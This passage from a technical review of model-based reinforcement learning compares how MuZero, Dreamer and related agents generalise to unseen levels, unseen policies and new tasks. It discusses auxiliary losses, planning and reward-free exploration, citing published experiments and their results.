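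ReCoRe's contrastive loss failed completely without depth prediction, although a contrastive loss had worked well when added to MuZero. Poudel and colleagues attribute the failure to collapse. MuZero's encoder learns from value and policy errors, which can counteract collapse, but DreamerV2's encoder does not. MuZero's contrastive loss also requires predicting future frames from actions, whereas ReCoRe's matches altered copies of the same frame.

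Frozen pretrained features reached 50%, which seems to conflict with the results of Schneider and colleagues. But the DreamerV2 agent trained from scratch hardly ever succeeded in the unseen homes, so it was much easier to beat than their baseline. The scores also cover only unseen homes, so they do not show whether an agent failed because the home was new or because it had never learned to navigate.

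### When errors in the latent state help

An extra loss could also improve generalisation without adding useful information. Fang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unraveling and Improving Generalization in World Models*, argue that modest errors in the latent state can make a model more robust. Their analysis uses stochastic differential equations, but one dimension is enough to show the idea. If training adds a small random error $\varepsilon$ with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ to a latent value $z$, the average loss is approximately

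$$\mathbb{E}[L(z+\varepsilon)] \approx L(z) + \mu L'(z) + \tfrac12(\sigma^2 + \mu^2)\,L''(z)$$

With $\mu = 0$, only the curvature term remains. Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.1 and two solutions have the same loss without errors, but one has a curvature of 1 and the other 100. The errors add 0.005 to the loss of the first and 0.5 to the loss of the second. Training then favours the flatter solution, which small disturbances affect less. If the errors tend to go in one direction, the term with $\mu$ introduces a bias that can destabilise training.

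To limit this bias, Fang and colleagues penalised the dynamics model for reacting strongly to small changes in its input. Under normal conditions, a simulated walker scored about 967 with or without the penalty. The penalty raised the walker's score from 333 to 619 when the images contained strong noise, and from 381 to 679 when gravity was about a fifth of its normal strength. With a four-legged robot and moderately reduced gravity, however, it lowered the score from 875 to 753.

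These tests disturb a familiar environment and don't include new levels, but they suggest a control experiment for MuZero. Reconstruction or latent prediction might help partly by making the model less sensitive to small errors, regardless of what it adds to the latent state. Training MuZero with this penalty in place of a self-supervised loss would show how much of the gain comes from smoothness alone.

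### Later tests with unseen levels

Most later work on unseen levels keeps the training signals fixed and changes something else. Franceschelli and Musolesi (2024), in *Do Agents Dream of Electric Sheep?*, trained a Dreamer-style agent on 200 levels of four Procgen games and changed the imagined sequences from which its policy learned. Starting these sequences from random latent states gave better scores across the full range of levels than starting from recorded states. Also distorting some of the imagined states helped only slightly, and only in the two games with sparse rewards. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) also trains agents inside a world model learned from fixed recordings, and varies the order in which they practise imagined situations.

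Nguyen and Lee (2025), in *Language-conditioned world model improves policy generalization by reading environmental descriptions*, removed the decoder from DreamerV3 and tested the agent on unseen games whose rules it had to read in a short text. The agent generalised better than the agents it was compared with in several settings. But Nguyen and Lee also added a new encoder that links each sentence to an object on the screen, and trained the agent to predict rewards several steps ahead, so the result does not isolate the effect of removing the decoder.

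*Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) compares training signals more directly, in video models. The encoder first learns by reconstruction, and further training then adds either latent prediction or prediction of the action between two frames. Either addition improved the video generated by a world model trained on the frozen encodings, especially in unfamiliar conditions and towards the end of long sequences. Latent prediction did better over long sequences, while action prediction did better in familiar conditions and produced more realistic images in unfamiliar ones. As with MuZero, combining signals helped, but here the researchers measured prediction quality rather than an agent's score in new levels.

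## Unseen policies: how far MuZero's model can be trusted

Even in a familiar maze, an agent that changes its behaviour can encounter situations its world model hasn't trained on. Suppose the agent has always run away from the ghost. Its recordings contain many escapes, but no attempt to lure the ghost away from the coins. To find out whether luring works, the agent has to simulate it with a model that has never trained on an example.

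Planning routinely creates this problem because it looks for a better policy than the current one, and a better policy has to act differently somewhere. If the model overestimates the value of luring, the agent may try it, and training on the new recordings corrects the model. But if the model underestimates that value, the agent never tries luring and so never collects the data that would reveal the mistake.

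*TD-M(PC)$^2$* (2025) describes a related mismatch in agents that choose actions with a planner but also train a separate policy network. The planner may never visit situations that the policy network would lead to, so the value function's errors in those situations remain.

### Measuring errors in predicted value

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested how well MuZero's model generalises to unfamiliar behaviour. The researchers trained 30 agents on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a cart), 30 on Lunar Lander (landing a spacecraft) and 20 on the Atari game Breakout, although their appendix lists only ten random seeds for Breakout. They saved each agent at several points in training.

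Their measure, the value prediction error, compares the rewards that a sequence of actions really earns with the rewards that the model predicts for it. For a sequence of $h$ actions starting at step $t$, it is

$$\left|\,\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k r_{t+k} \;-\; \sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k \hat r_{t+k}\,\right|$$

where $r$ is a real reward and $\hat r$ a predicted one. The model sees only the starting observation and has to simulate the rest.

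Suppose three moves in the maze earn rewards of 0, 0 and 1, the model predicts 0, 0.1 and 0.4, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The real value is $0.81$ and the predicted value is $0.09 + 0.324 = 0.414$, so the error is 0.396. The error over the first two moves alone is 0.09.

For a whole policy, He and colleagues average the signed differences over the sequences the policy might choose, then take the absolute value. If the policy chooses the sequence above half the time, and otherwise chooses one the model overrates by 0.3, the policy's error is $|0.5 \times 0.396 - 0.5 \times 0.3| = 0.048$. A model can therefore evaluate a policy well but still misjudge the individual sequences that a search has to compare.

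### Familiar and unfamiliar behaviour

He et al. began with the easiest case, the policy that was collecting the agent's data. They looked no further ahead than the model had during training (ten steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, five in Breakout). The model's error was close to zero at very short horizons but grew steadily at longer ones. So even for the agent's own behaviour, the model was not fully value equivalent, meaning that it did not always give the same value updates as the real environment.

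To test less familiar behaviour, they evaluated every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and four actions in each of the other two games, then ranked the sequences by how likely MuZero was to choose them. In all three environments, the model made larger errors on less likely sequences. This pattern seemed to become clearer with more training, possibly because the policy became more predictable.

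Large penalties may be a cause as well as lack of data. Unlikely sequences probably include more blunders, and a crash in Lunar Lander brings a large penalty, so the model's error in predicting the reward can be larger.

Many of these sequences are also ones that no sensible player would choose. He et al. therefore used models from one point in training to evaluate the same agent's policy from another. Each model was most accurate for the policy from the same point in training. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors when evaluating later, better policies. If a model can't predict that a policy is good, a search using that model is unlikely to find the policy, however many moves it covers.

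The effect was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because five steps are too few for different policies to earn different rewards. At 50 steps, errors were much larger in all three environments and the mismatch was more pronounced, but the models were also running far beyond the horizon they had trained on.

### How the policy prior protects the search

MuZero rarely has to rely on its model for very unlikely actions, because its policy network guides the search. The network's probability for each action is called the policy prior. From a latent state $z$, the search follows the action $a$ with the highest

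$$Q(z,a) + c\,\pi(a \mid z)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(z,b)}}{1+N(z,a)}$$

Here $Q$ is the search's current value estimate, $\pi$ is the prior, $N$ counts how often the search has tried each action, and $c$ is about 1.25. The second term favours actions that have a high prior probability from the policy network and that the search has rarely tried.

Suppose two actions have equal value estimates, but the prior gives one a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.02. The search tries the unlikely action only after about 45 visits to the likely one, and a typical Atari search has only 50 simulations. With a uniform prior over four actions, it would try each within the first four simulations. MuZero adds random noise to the prior during training, which makes unlikely actions somewhat more common.

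He et al. compared searches that used the learned prior with searches that used a uniform one. They also replaced the value network's estimates at the ends of simulated paths with random play inside the model, so that the value network could not compensate for the model's errors.

| Environment | Learned model, uniform prior | Learned model, learned prior |
|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | worked partly, but much worse than with the true model | better than the policy network alone, given enough simulations |
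| Lunar Lander | failed completely | better than the policy network alone, given enough simulations |
| Breakout | failed completely | no better than the policy network alone |

Even with the learned prior, the improvement in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander was small compared with the improvement under the true model. In these two environments, removing the prior also hurt performance more with the learned model than with the true one, which points to errors in the learned model. Breakout did not show this difference, so the failure there may partly reflect how hard the game is to search without guidance.

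This test is harsher than MuZero's normal search because random play consists largely of unlikely action sequences, for which the model is least accurate. When MuZero's search used its value network, it did clearly outperform the policy network in all three environments throughout training, so some of that advantage may come from the value network rather than the model.

The researchers also tested more directly whether the prior steers the search towards accurate predictions. In Cart Pole, after 2,000 training steps, the simulated paths had smaller value errors with the learned prior than with the uniform one. As well as saving time, the prior therefore keeps the search close to behaviour that the model has learned to predict, but this makes very different policies harder to discover.

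### How much planning contributes

If planning with the model brings only limited improvement, something else must explain MuZero's strong results. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) measured how much MuZero gains from search on eight tasks, including Atari games, robot control, Go and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. In the table, 0% is an untrained agent's score and 100% is full MuZero's.

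| Use of deep search | Median performance |
|---|---|
| None, only one-step lookahead to compute training targets | 46.7% |
| Computing training targets | 68.5% |
| Choosing actions during training | 66.7% |
| Both of these | 90.3% |
| Both, and choosing actions in the final test | 100% |

Most of the benefit of search came during training. In a direct comparison on seven of the tasks, searching during the final test added 7.4 percentage points. It helped most in Go and in Acrobot, where the agent swings up a double pendulum. Looking only two steps ahead during training was enough for reasonable results, even in Go and Sokoban.

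When search chooses the actions during training, the model trains on the resulting data, which contains the kind of behaviour it will later have to predict. This may be one reason choosing actions by search and computing targets by search worked so much better together.

Hamrick and colleagues also replaced MuZero's search with one that tries all actions in turn and ignores the prior. Performance collapsed, even when the search used the real simulator, which is a perfect model, instead of the learned one. With the simulator, the errors came from the value function, which is apparently also unreliable for actions that the policy seldom takes.

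The same weakness limits planning in new mazes. In a simplified version of Ms. Pac-Man, Hamrick and colleagues trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and tested them on others. Searching with the learned model helped very slightly up to 125 simulations per move, after which performance dropped sharply. Searching with the real simulator helped more, especially for agents that had trained on few mazes, but they still did much worse than agents trained on the test mazes.

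Jinke He and colleagues suggest that the model may mainly provide a better representation for predicting values and policies, much as a deeper network might. Learning to predict several steps ahead could make the latent state more useful even if the agent hardly plans with it. This apparently happened with the Q-learning agent that Anand and colleagues tested without search. In the propositions accompanying a dissertation, Jinke He (*Exploring learned abstract models for efficient planning and learning*) argues more broadly that MuZero's success is not simply that of AlphaZero, its predecessor with access to the true rules, plus a learned model.

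Hamrick's results complicate this reading a little. Search produces the training targets and much of the useful data, so the model contributes through planning as well as the representation. Small improvements over the current policy can also accumulate, because after each one the agent collects new data that the model can learn from.

### Latent states that drift from the encoder's

The way MuZero's latent states evolve may explain some of the errors. In *Visualizing MuZero Models*, de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021) trained small agents with latent states of four or eight numbers. In MountainCar, where a car has to rock back and forth to gain enough speed to climb a hill, the encoder largely recovered the car's position and speed, although no loss term required this. It also placed states close together if the car could move quickly between them.

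The researchers then plotted the same drive twice, first by encoding every real observation along the route, then by encoding only the starting observation and letting the dynamics function predict the later states. The two paths diverged, and the predicted states were often in a completely different region of the latent space.

MuZero's loss allows the encoder's representation of a situation to differ from the one the dynamics model predicts. The prediction network then has to learn the value of the same situation twice, once for each representation. De Vries and colleagues argue that this could waste opportunities to generalise.

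A model whose predictions diverge may still be good for planning. In a simulated maze for a four-legged robot, *VPFlow* compared a model trained to predict values with one trained to predict latent states. The value-trained model made larger latent errors over 16 steps but smaller value errors, and the agent still reached its goal. The errors that He and colleagues measured are stronger evidence of a poor planning model, because they are differences between predicted and real rewards.

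De Vries and colleagues also tested their MountainCar agents by showing them a real observation only at intervals. All the agents coped with intervals of up to ten steps, although their models had trained on sequences of three. One agent, trained with an extra loss that pulled predicted states towards the encoder's, still solved the task with intervals of 200 steps, the length of a whole episode. Each variant ran only once in this test. The agents also chose their own actions, so a model can pass the test and still misjudge an unfamiliar policy.

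### When search averages out errors

A search averages the values along many simulated paths, so errors in individual predictions can cancel. Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, studied this in 9×9 Go, Gomoku (a game of getting five stones in a row), Breakout, Ms. Pac-Man and Pong. They added a decoder to MuZero to turn its latent states back into images.

The images became less accurate the further ahead the model predicted, and did so faster in the Atari games than in the board games. In Breakout, the decoder often failed to draw the ball even from the encoding of the current frame. Errors were also generally larger when Guei and colleagues tested the finished model on games from early in training, which contained positions it no longer encountered. Previous work by He and colleagues found that early models misjudge later policies, and Guei and colleagues'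 result suggests that late models can also lose accuracy on old behaviour.

In Go, the values predicted for individual positions drifted further from the encoder-based estimates as the model looked ahead. Averages over 15 or 30 positions were much closer to the averaged estimates, because the model overestimated some positions and underestimated others, and these errors offset each other. Averaging would not remove a consistent bias. In Pong, the errors stayed within limits but did not cancel.

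More simulations improved play in Go and Gomoku and made no difference in Pong, where the agent already played almost perfectly. In Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man, performance fell once the number of simulations reached the thousands. Guei and colleagues suggest that accumulated value errors eventually make such a large search unreliable.

Guei and colleagues' results do not contradict those of He and colleagues. Guei's team measured value errors along recorded games, so the model was predicting the consequences of moves the agent had made. They also compared the model's values with the encoder's estimates, which may themselves be wrong. If the model is consistently too optimistic or pessimistic about an unfamiliar plan, averaging more predictions of that plan will not correct the error.

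### Would a richer training signal help?

He et al. hypothesise that adding a reconstruction or latent-prediction loss could help a model generalise when data are scarce, because each recorded step would provide more information, but they did not test this. Anand et al. found that such losses help MuZero on unseen levels. Unseen policies are a different problem, because the extra loss still trains the model only on actions the agent has taken. It could teach the model how the ghost moves before this affects any reward, but it cannot teach it how the ghost reacts to a move the agent never tries.

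Hamrick and colleagues added a reconstruction loss on five tasks. Agents began improving sooner on all of them except the humanoid task, but final performance was mostly unchanged. Acrobot was an exception. When the agent used search only to compute training targets and let the policy network choose actions, it earned reward only with reconstruction. This is close to the situation He and colleagues have in mind, because the search may favour actions that the policy network does not take. But rewards in Acrobot are sparse, so reconstruction may simply have provided a training signal before the agent had found any reward.

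In the experiments by de Vries and colleagues, adding either a decoder or a form of latent prediction made MuZero learn faster in MountainCar, where rewards are also sparse. Neither helped consistently in Cart Pole, where rewards are frequent.

EfficientZero takes its latent-prediction loss from SimSiam, which compares two encodings and uses a stop-gradient on one of them. According to *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021), which introduced EfficientZero, the next latent state provides much more supervision than a reward because it contains at least a few hundred numbers. But *LightZero* (2023), a benchmark of search-based agents, found that this loss slowed MuZero's early learning in board games.

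In *The impact of model learning losses on the sample efficiency of MuZero*, a TU Delft bachelor's thesis co-supervised by He, Popovici (2025) tested this loss and a reconstruction loss separately. Popovici added each loss to the MuZero Reanalyze baseline with a weight of 2, applied it over five predicted steps, and kept the network and other settings the same. The agents had about 100,000 interactions with each game, or roughly two hours of play. The table shows mean scores, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

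| Game | Runs | MuZero | Plus latent prediction | Plus reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 10 | 7.4 (2.9 to 12.1) | 12.1 (6.5 to 16.8) | 8.4 (3.3 to 13.3) |
| Breakout | 5 | 65.8 (43.4 to 101.4) | 87.6 (70.5 to 104.7) | 44.6 (35.4 to 53.9) |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 5 | 923 (786 to 1,043) | 649 (547 to 766) | 644 (549 to 741) |

Latent prediction had higher averages in Pong and Breakout, but latent prediction and reconstruction both did worse than plain MuZero in Ms. Pac-Man. In Breakout, one unusually good run raised plain MuZero's average. The other four runs averaged 48.5, close to the result with reconstruction, so there is little evidence that reconstruction hurt performance in that game.

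Scores also changed with the weight of the loss, but in no clear pattern. With latent prediction in Pong, weights of 2, 4, 8 and 16 gave average scores of 12.1, 3.7, 11.7 and 0.2. Individual runs varied so much that some of these differences may be due to chance. Implementation details can matter even more than the extra loss. Popovici's baseline scored 7.4 in Pong, whereas the EfficientZero paper reported −6.7 for its own MuZero baseline.

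The thesis offers at most mixed support for the hypothesis. It shows that a richer signal can help when data are scarce, but not why. Popovici measured game scores and did not measure value errors for unfamiliar policies, so even the gains in Pong and Breakout could come from faster learning on familiar behaviour.

### No matched test of Dreamer

These results do not show that Dreamer's model would handle unseen policies better. Dreamer trains its policy on imagined sequences, so its model must also predict the results of behaviour that differs from what was recorded. Its decoder might help the model track objects that have not yet affected the reward, but He and colleagues applied their test only to MuZero. They also caution against extending their conclusions to agents with additional losses.

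The test environments were fully observable and deterministic, and in two of them the latent state had only eight or ten numbers. In a game with random outcomes, even an accurate model could not predict the reward of every sequence. Larger models trained on more varied data might generalise better.

A matched test would compare a reward-driven model with a reconstructing model of the same size, trained on the same recordings. Researchers would choose action sequences that are rare or absent in the recordings, run them in the real environment and compare each model's predicted rewards with the real ones. A third model trained with both signals would show whether the signals complement each other.

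Comparing the models' overall errors in predicting the state would be less informative. *Not All Errors Matter* (Wang, Fan and Huang, 2026) tested 55 models in a small grid world where the agent has to fetch a key and open a door. Total prediction error had a rank correlation of −0.25 with planning success, compared with −0.84 for errors in the variables that affect decisions. Two of the models differed by 1% in total error, yet planning succeeded 97% of the time with one and 37% with the other. The better model's errors were all in irrelevant details, such as the position of a distracting object, while most of the other's harmful errors were in things like the positions of the agent and the key.

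## New tasks in the same environment

A new reward leaves the environment unchanged, so what a world model has learned about walls, ghosts and movement still applies. The DreamerV2 remark seems most plausible here, because a latent state trained on old rewards may lack information that the new reward depends on, as with the merged red and blue coins. But an agent can also fail at a new task for reasons unrelated to its training signals.

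### New tasks for a robot arm

Anand and colleagues also tested MuZero on new tasks in Meta-World. The ML-10 benchmark has ten training tasks and ML-45 has 45, and both hold out other tasks for testing. The agents trained on images for 50 million frames, then attempted the new tasks without further training (zero-shot). In a separate test, the agents first trained on the new tasks for another 10 million frames (fine-tuning). The table shows the percentage of successful attempts.

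| Agent | ML-10, training tasks | ML-10, new tasks, zero-shot | ML-10, new tasks, fine-tuned | ML-45, training tasks | ML-45, new tasks, zero-shot | ML-45, new tasks, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 85.2 | 6.8 | 80.1 | 55.9 | 10.8 | 78.1 |
| MuZero | 97.6 | 26.5 | 94.1 | 77.2 | 17.7 | 76.7 |
| MuZero plus reconstruction | 97.8 | 25.0 | 97.5 | 74.9 | 18.5 | 81.7 |
| MuZero plus contrastive loss | 78.1 | 17.0 | 60.0 | 57.5 | 12.5 | 77.3 |
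| MuZero plus latent prediction | 82.5 | 17.8 | 51.3 | 54.4 | 16.0 | 77.2 |

MuZero beat Q-learning zero-shot on both benchmarks, but adding reconstruction made almost no difference. Each agent had only two or three runs, so changes of about one percentage point are weak evidence.

Agents trained with the contrastive and latent-prediction losses had the highest average scores on Procgen, but here the same losses lowered zero-shot success, even at a tenth of the weight used on Procgen. They also lowered success on the training tasks, so the agents had less skill to transfer. On ML-45, the latent-prediction agent's success rate on new tasks was 29% of its rate on training tasks, compared with 23% for plain MuZero. The losses may therefore have hurt learning in general rather than transfer specifically.

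Earlier training helped somewhat with fine-tuning, as Q-learning and MuZero agents both learned the new tasks faster than they did from scratch. Reconstruction did not speed up learning, although final success rates were slightly higher with it.

All these encoders learned from rewards, so the experiment shows the effect of adding another signal to reward, but not of removing reward. Zero-shot success also depends on whether the agent can infer the new task from the last 15 images and the rewards it has received so far, because it isn't told what the task is. It could fail even if its latent state records a drawer perfectly, since that doesn't tell it whether to open or close the drawer.

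### Loss, data and reward discovery

Anand and colleagues suggest several reasons for the weak transfer. The recordings mostly show behaviour suited to the training tasks, so the model may be inaccurate elsewhere. Gradients from the training tasks may also make the latent state over-represent the features those tasks need. During fine-tuning, the agent has to discover what earns reward, which may be the main obstacle even if its model is good. A memory of 15 frames may also be too short for working out the task. They did not test these explanations separately.

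Suppose the maze game now gives points only for reaching the exit. An agent trained to collect coins could fail because of:

- The loss: the encoder left out the exit door because no training error depended on it.
- The data: the agent never entered the wing with the exit, so no loss could have taught the model about it.
- Reward discovery: the model represents the door and the route to it, but the agent does not know that the door is worth points.

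More exploration does not help if the encoder discards information about the door, and adding a decoder does not help if the door appears in no recording. Neither change makes the agent go to the door. To measure the effect of one of these three causes, researchers have to hold the other two fixed.

The Meta-World test mixes all three, so the similar scores with and without reconstruction do not show that the latent state is unimportant. An agent that does not know its goal may be unable to benefit from a better latent state. Researchers can remove the need to discover the reward by giving the agent the new reward function.

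### Exploring before the task arrives

An early agent of this kind was Plan2Explore, which Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020), in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, built on the first Dreamer. It starts with a few random episodes and then repeats four steps:

1. Train the world model, including its image decoder, on all recordings so far.
2. Train five small networks to predict the encoding of the next image from the current latent state and an action.
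3. Train an exploration policy in imagination, with a reward for reaching situations where the five predictions disagree.
4. Run this policy in the real environment and add the results to the recordings.

For each new task, the researchers supply its reward function and use it to label the old recordings. The agent trains a reward head on these labels, so it doesn't have to find the reward by trial and error, and then learns a new policy in imagination.

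The exploration reward is the variance of the $K = 5$ predictions $\mu_k$ around their average $\bar\mu$:

$$D(s_t, a_t) = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K} (\mu_k - \bar\mu)^2$$

In a corridor the agent has never visited, the five networks might predict 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 for some feature, which gives a reward of 0.1. If a torch is on (1) or off (0) at random, all five networks predict the average, 0.5, after enough data, so their predictions match and the reward is zero. An agent rewarded for squared prediction error would keep receiving a reward of 0.25 for watching the torch.

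Sekar and colleagues tested Plan2Explore on 20 control-suite tasks after 3.5 million steps without task reward. It averaged 564 points zero-shot, compared with 695 for Dreamer agents trained with each task's reward throughout. The gap varied widely across tasks. Plan2Explore did better than Dreamer at making a one-legged robot hop (433 against 337) but far worse at making a four-legged one walk (183 against 921).

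A world model that learned from random actions instead of Plan2Explore's exploration averaged 342. It had the same losses, amount of experience and reward labels as Plan2Explore, so this comparison isolates the effect of the data. In Cheetah Run, random actions led to a score of less than 1 and Plan2Explore's exploration led to 784, presumably because random actions rarely make the body run. Random actions were sometimes better, such as in a task where a finger has to turn an object to a target angle (464 against 271).

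Sekar and colleagues also tested whether a model trained for one task would work for others. They trained an ordinary Dreamer agent to make the cheetah body run forwards, then tested it on running backwards and on flipping in either direction. This agent did about as badly on the new tasks as a model trained on random actions, while Plan2Explore did well on all of them.

The ordinary agent differed in two ways: reward gradients had shaped its latent state, and its recordings mostly showed forward running. The result is therefore not direct support for training without reward. The ordinary agent probably failed to run backwards because it lacked examples of a cheetah doing so. Its latent state seems a less likely cause, because the old and new rewards both depend on the body's speed, with the sign reversed, and both agents had a decoder that trained the encoder to record the body's position.

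### Twenty-four ways to explore

*Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* applies a similar procedure to DreamerV3 with 24 exploration rewards from three families. Curiosity rewards favour situations where the agent's predictions are poor or disagree with one another, entropy rewards favour rare states, and competency rewards favour behaviour with distinguishable outcomes.

During exploration, a stop-gradient prevents task-reward errors from reaching the world model, and the researchers also switch off DreamerV3's value loss on recorded data. The error from predicting whether the episode continues still reaches the latent state, so in the maze game the encoder would still learn from the moments when the ghost catches the character.

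The observation loss takes one of three forms. DreamerV3 reconstructs the observation, R2-Dreamer uses its redundancy-reduction loss, and NE-Dreamer applies the same kind of loss to a prediction of the next observation's encoding.

In the zero-shot tests, the agents first explored without task reward and then learned each task in imagination. The researchers tested only the reconstructing version on 25 control-suite tasks, which used joint positions and similar readings as input. After a million steps, agents trained with many of the exploration rewards scored about as high as a supervised agent, which had trained on the task reward. On Craftax Classic, a faster version of Crafter with image input, the best combination reached only 51% of the supervised agent's score after 5 million steps.

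The researchers attribute the difference to the structure of Craftax, where an agent has to combine resources over long sequences, rather than to the use of images. Transfer from images still worked well for a simulated walker that explored one environment and then learned to stand, walk and run.

Reconstruction generally did better than the decoder-free signals on Craftax, though competency methods worked better without reconstruction. For the walker, R2-Dreamer could transfer strongly from joint readings, while reconstruction worked particularly well from images when combined with curiosity or entropy. The images had no videos playing in the background, so these experiments did not test reconstruction's main weakness.

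The researchers caution that the three versions differ in more than their losses. For example, NE-Dreamer has an additional transformer, and R2-Dreamer multiplies its observation loss by 0.05. The data may also differ. Each exploration reward is computed from the model's memory $h_t$, so changing the loss can change where the agent goes.

The experiment isolates the effect of the data better because the exploration rewards are computed from the latent state through a stop-gradient, so they influence the world model only through the recordings they produce. Among the methods the researchers single out, the average gain over training from scratch across nine fine-tuning tests ranged from −1.7% to 25.8% of a fully supervised agent's score. A more elaborate exploration reward was not necessarily better. Simple prediction error on the model's latent state gained 17.7%, compared with 12.8% for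 a version that learns separate features for the purpose.

For fine-tuning, the researchers kept the world model and its recordings but gave the agent a new actor, critic and reward head. They trained these for 5,000 updates with the world model frozen. The agent then began practising the task, and reward gradients could change the latent state. The best agent on Craftax combined reconstruction with Never Give Up, an exploration reward that multiplies novelty within the episode by novelty over the agent's whole history. After 500,000 steps of practice it scored 15.8, while an agent trained from scratch scored 5.9 and would have needed about 3.1 million steps to reach the same score.

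That sixfold saving doesn't include the 5 million steps of exploration, so for a single task, exploring first takes more steps in total. If it saved 2.6 million steps on every task, exploring first would take fewer steps in total after two tasks. The agent that explored first also kept its old recordings, which the agent trained from scratch did not have. Training a fresh model on those recordings would show how much of the gain came from the learned representation.

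Training a policy for longer in imagination could make later learning worse. On Craftax, up to 50,000 policy updates inside the frozen model improved zero-shot scores but reduced how much the agent gained from real practice, and 500,000 updates reduced that gain further. The researchers suspect that the model is accurate in familiar situations but poor at the transitions needed for further progress, and that longer training in it therefore fits the policy more closely to what the model already covers. For the walker, longer training in imagination improved both zero-shot scores and the gain from real practice.

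In a simulated kitchen, some agents explored without reward, and a supervised agent learned to move a kettle. An agent trained with one curiosity method then opened the microwave in every test, but none of the 24 agents could open a hinged cabinet, so exploring without reward did not prepare them for every task in the room.

### Planning from recordings without rewards

Training every method on the same fixed recordings removes differences in exploration. *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* (Sobal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces 23 datasets of a point moving through rooms and mazes. Its method, PLDM, learns an encoder and a dynamics model by latent prediction. To prevent collapse, PLDM adds losses that keep the features varied and uncorrelated, and an action-prediction loss similar to MuDreamer's.

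PLDM has no decoder and no reward head. Like LeWorldModel, it searches for actions whose predicted latent states lie close to the encoding of a goal observation, but its cost sums the distances at every step instead of using only the last one. The researchers supply the goal, so the agent has no reward to discover. Reversing the sign of the cost was enough to make the agent move away from the given state. With no further training, it could then evade a pursuer whose position it received at each step. It did so better than HILP, which learns a latent space where distance reflects the number of steps between two states and trains a policy to move through that space in any direction.

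The experiments also show how data and loss interact. In a world with two rooms, PLDM reached goals in the other room 79.6% of the time. When Sobal and colleagues trained it with the same loss on the same amount of data, but used recordings in which the point never passed through the door, its success rate fell to 34.4%. HILP succeeded every time with either dataset, so the recordings without door crossings evidently contained enough information to solve the task, but PLDM could not make full use of it.

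PLDM was stronger when the maze layout changed. After training on random movements in five mazes, it was the only one of six methods to navigate unseen layouts reliably. The other five train a policy instead of planning, so this result may be due as much to planning as to the latent state. Planning was slow, taking 13.4 seconds per episode, compared with 0.12 seconds for one of the policies.

All these tasks involve approaching or avoiding a single state, so a distance-based cost suits them. Collecting every coin in a maze can't be described that simply. Sobal and colleagues also did not train a version with a decoder or with reward, so their results show that latent prediction can support new tasks, but not that it does so better than other signals.

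### Dreamer 4 and unlabelled video

Recordings of human play can replace exploration altogether. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained Dreamer 4 on 2,541 hours of people playing Minecraft, without letting the agent play until the final test. Different signals shape different parts of the model at different times:

| Phase | What trains | Training signals |
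|---|---|---|
| Video compression | encoder and decoder | reconstructing frames with up to 90% of their patches hidden |
| Prediction | dynamics model, with the encoder frozen | recovering clean encodings from noisy ones, given past frames and actions |
| Adding tasks | dynamics model, policy head and reward head | the same prediction loss, plus the players' actions and the rewards |
| Imagination | policy and value heads only | predicted rewards |

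Reward errors can therefore change the dynamics model in the third phase but never the encoder. In the last phase, the policy learns on top of a frozen model, much as in the aircraft-engine experiment.

The finished agent obtained diamonds in 0.7% of 1,000 hour-long episodes and made an iron pickaxe in 29%. An agent built on Gemma 3, a model pretrained on images and text, made the pickaxe in 11%. Part of the difference came from practice in imagination, but the policy built on the world model did better even when both agents only imitated the human players. Hafner and colleagues conclude that predicting video teaches a model things useful for decisions. However, the world model had trained on far more Minecraft footage than Gemma 3 is likely to have seen, which may explain some of its advantage.

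In separate experiments, the model trained on all the video but without most of the labels recording the players' actions. With 100 hours of labels, it scored 85% on pixel accuracy and 100% on structural similarity, on a scale where 0% is a model trained with no action labels and 100% is one trained with all of them. With labels only from Minecraft's ordinary landscape, it scored 76% and 80% on the same measures in two other dimensions of the game, which look very different and appeared in training only as unlabelled video.

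Most of what the model learns can thus come from video without actions or rewards, but the researchers measured the accuracy of generated frames, not success at tasks. The diamond agent trained with all the action labels, and the human players had already completed its 20 tasks in the recordings. Neither experiment tests a reward that was absent from training.

### When the agent knows the new reward

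A more direct test is to change only the reward and tell the agent the new reward. In *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models*, Tamassia, De Smet and Marra (2026) trained agents to reach a goal in one of four rooms and then moved the goal to the opposite room. They used two versions of this task in a grid world, two in a three-dimensional world, and a box-pushing puzzle with new target positions.

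Their model adds a bottleneck to DreamerV3. A small network predicts a few named properties from the latent state, such as the agent's coordinates, and a known formula turns these into a reward. If the model gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 to the goal's horizontal and vertical coordinates, the predicted chance of a reward is their product, 0.72. For a new goal, the researchers put new coordinates into the formula and don't need to train a reward head.

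With the true coordinates as an additional training target, the model adapted almost immediately to all five new tasks by training a new policy in imagination. Without further training, a tree search in the learned model solved 75.6% of a range of test problems, compared with 79.3% for the same search in a perfect simulator. What the model had learned about the environment therefore transferred well, and most of the failures came from the search. As with masks and depth maps, though, a designer had to know in advance which properties future rewards would depend on.

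Tamassia and colleagues gave ordinary DreamerV3 the new reward by relabelling old recordings, as is done for Plan2Explore. With its world model frozen, DreamerV3 failed on all five tasks, so reward discovery cannot be the only obstacle. Some of the failures are weak evidence about transfer, because DreamerV3 had not reliably learned the original task in the larger grid or the box-pushing puzzle. Another possible cause is that the relabelled recordings contained few rewards, since the agent had trained to reach the old goal and may seldom have visited the new one.

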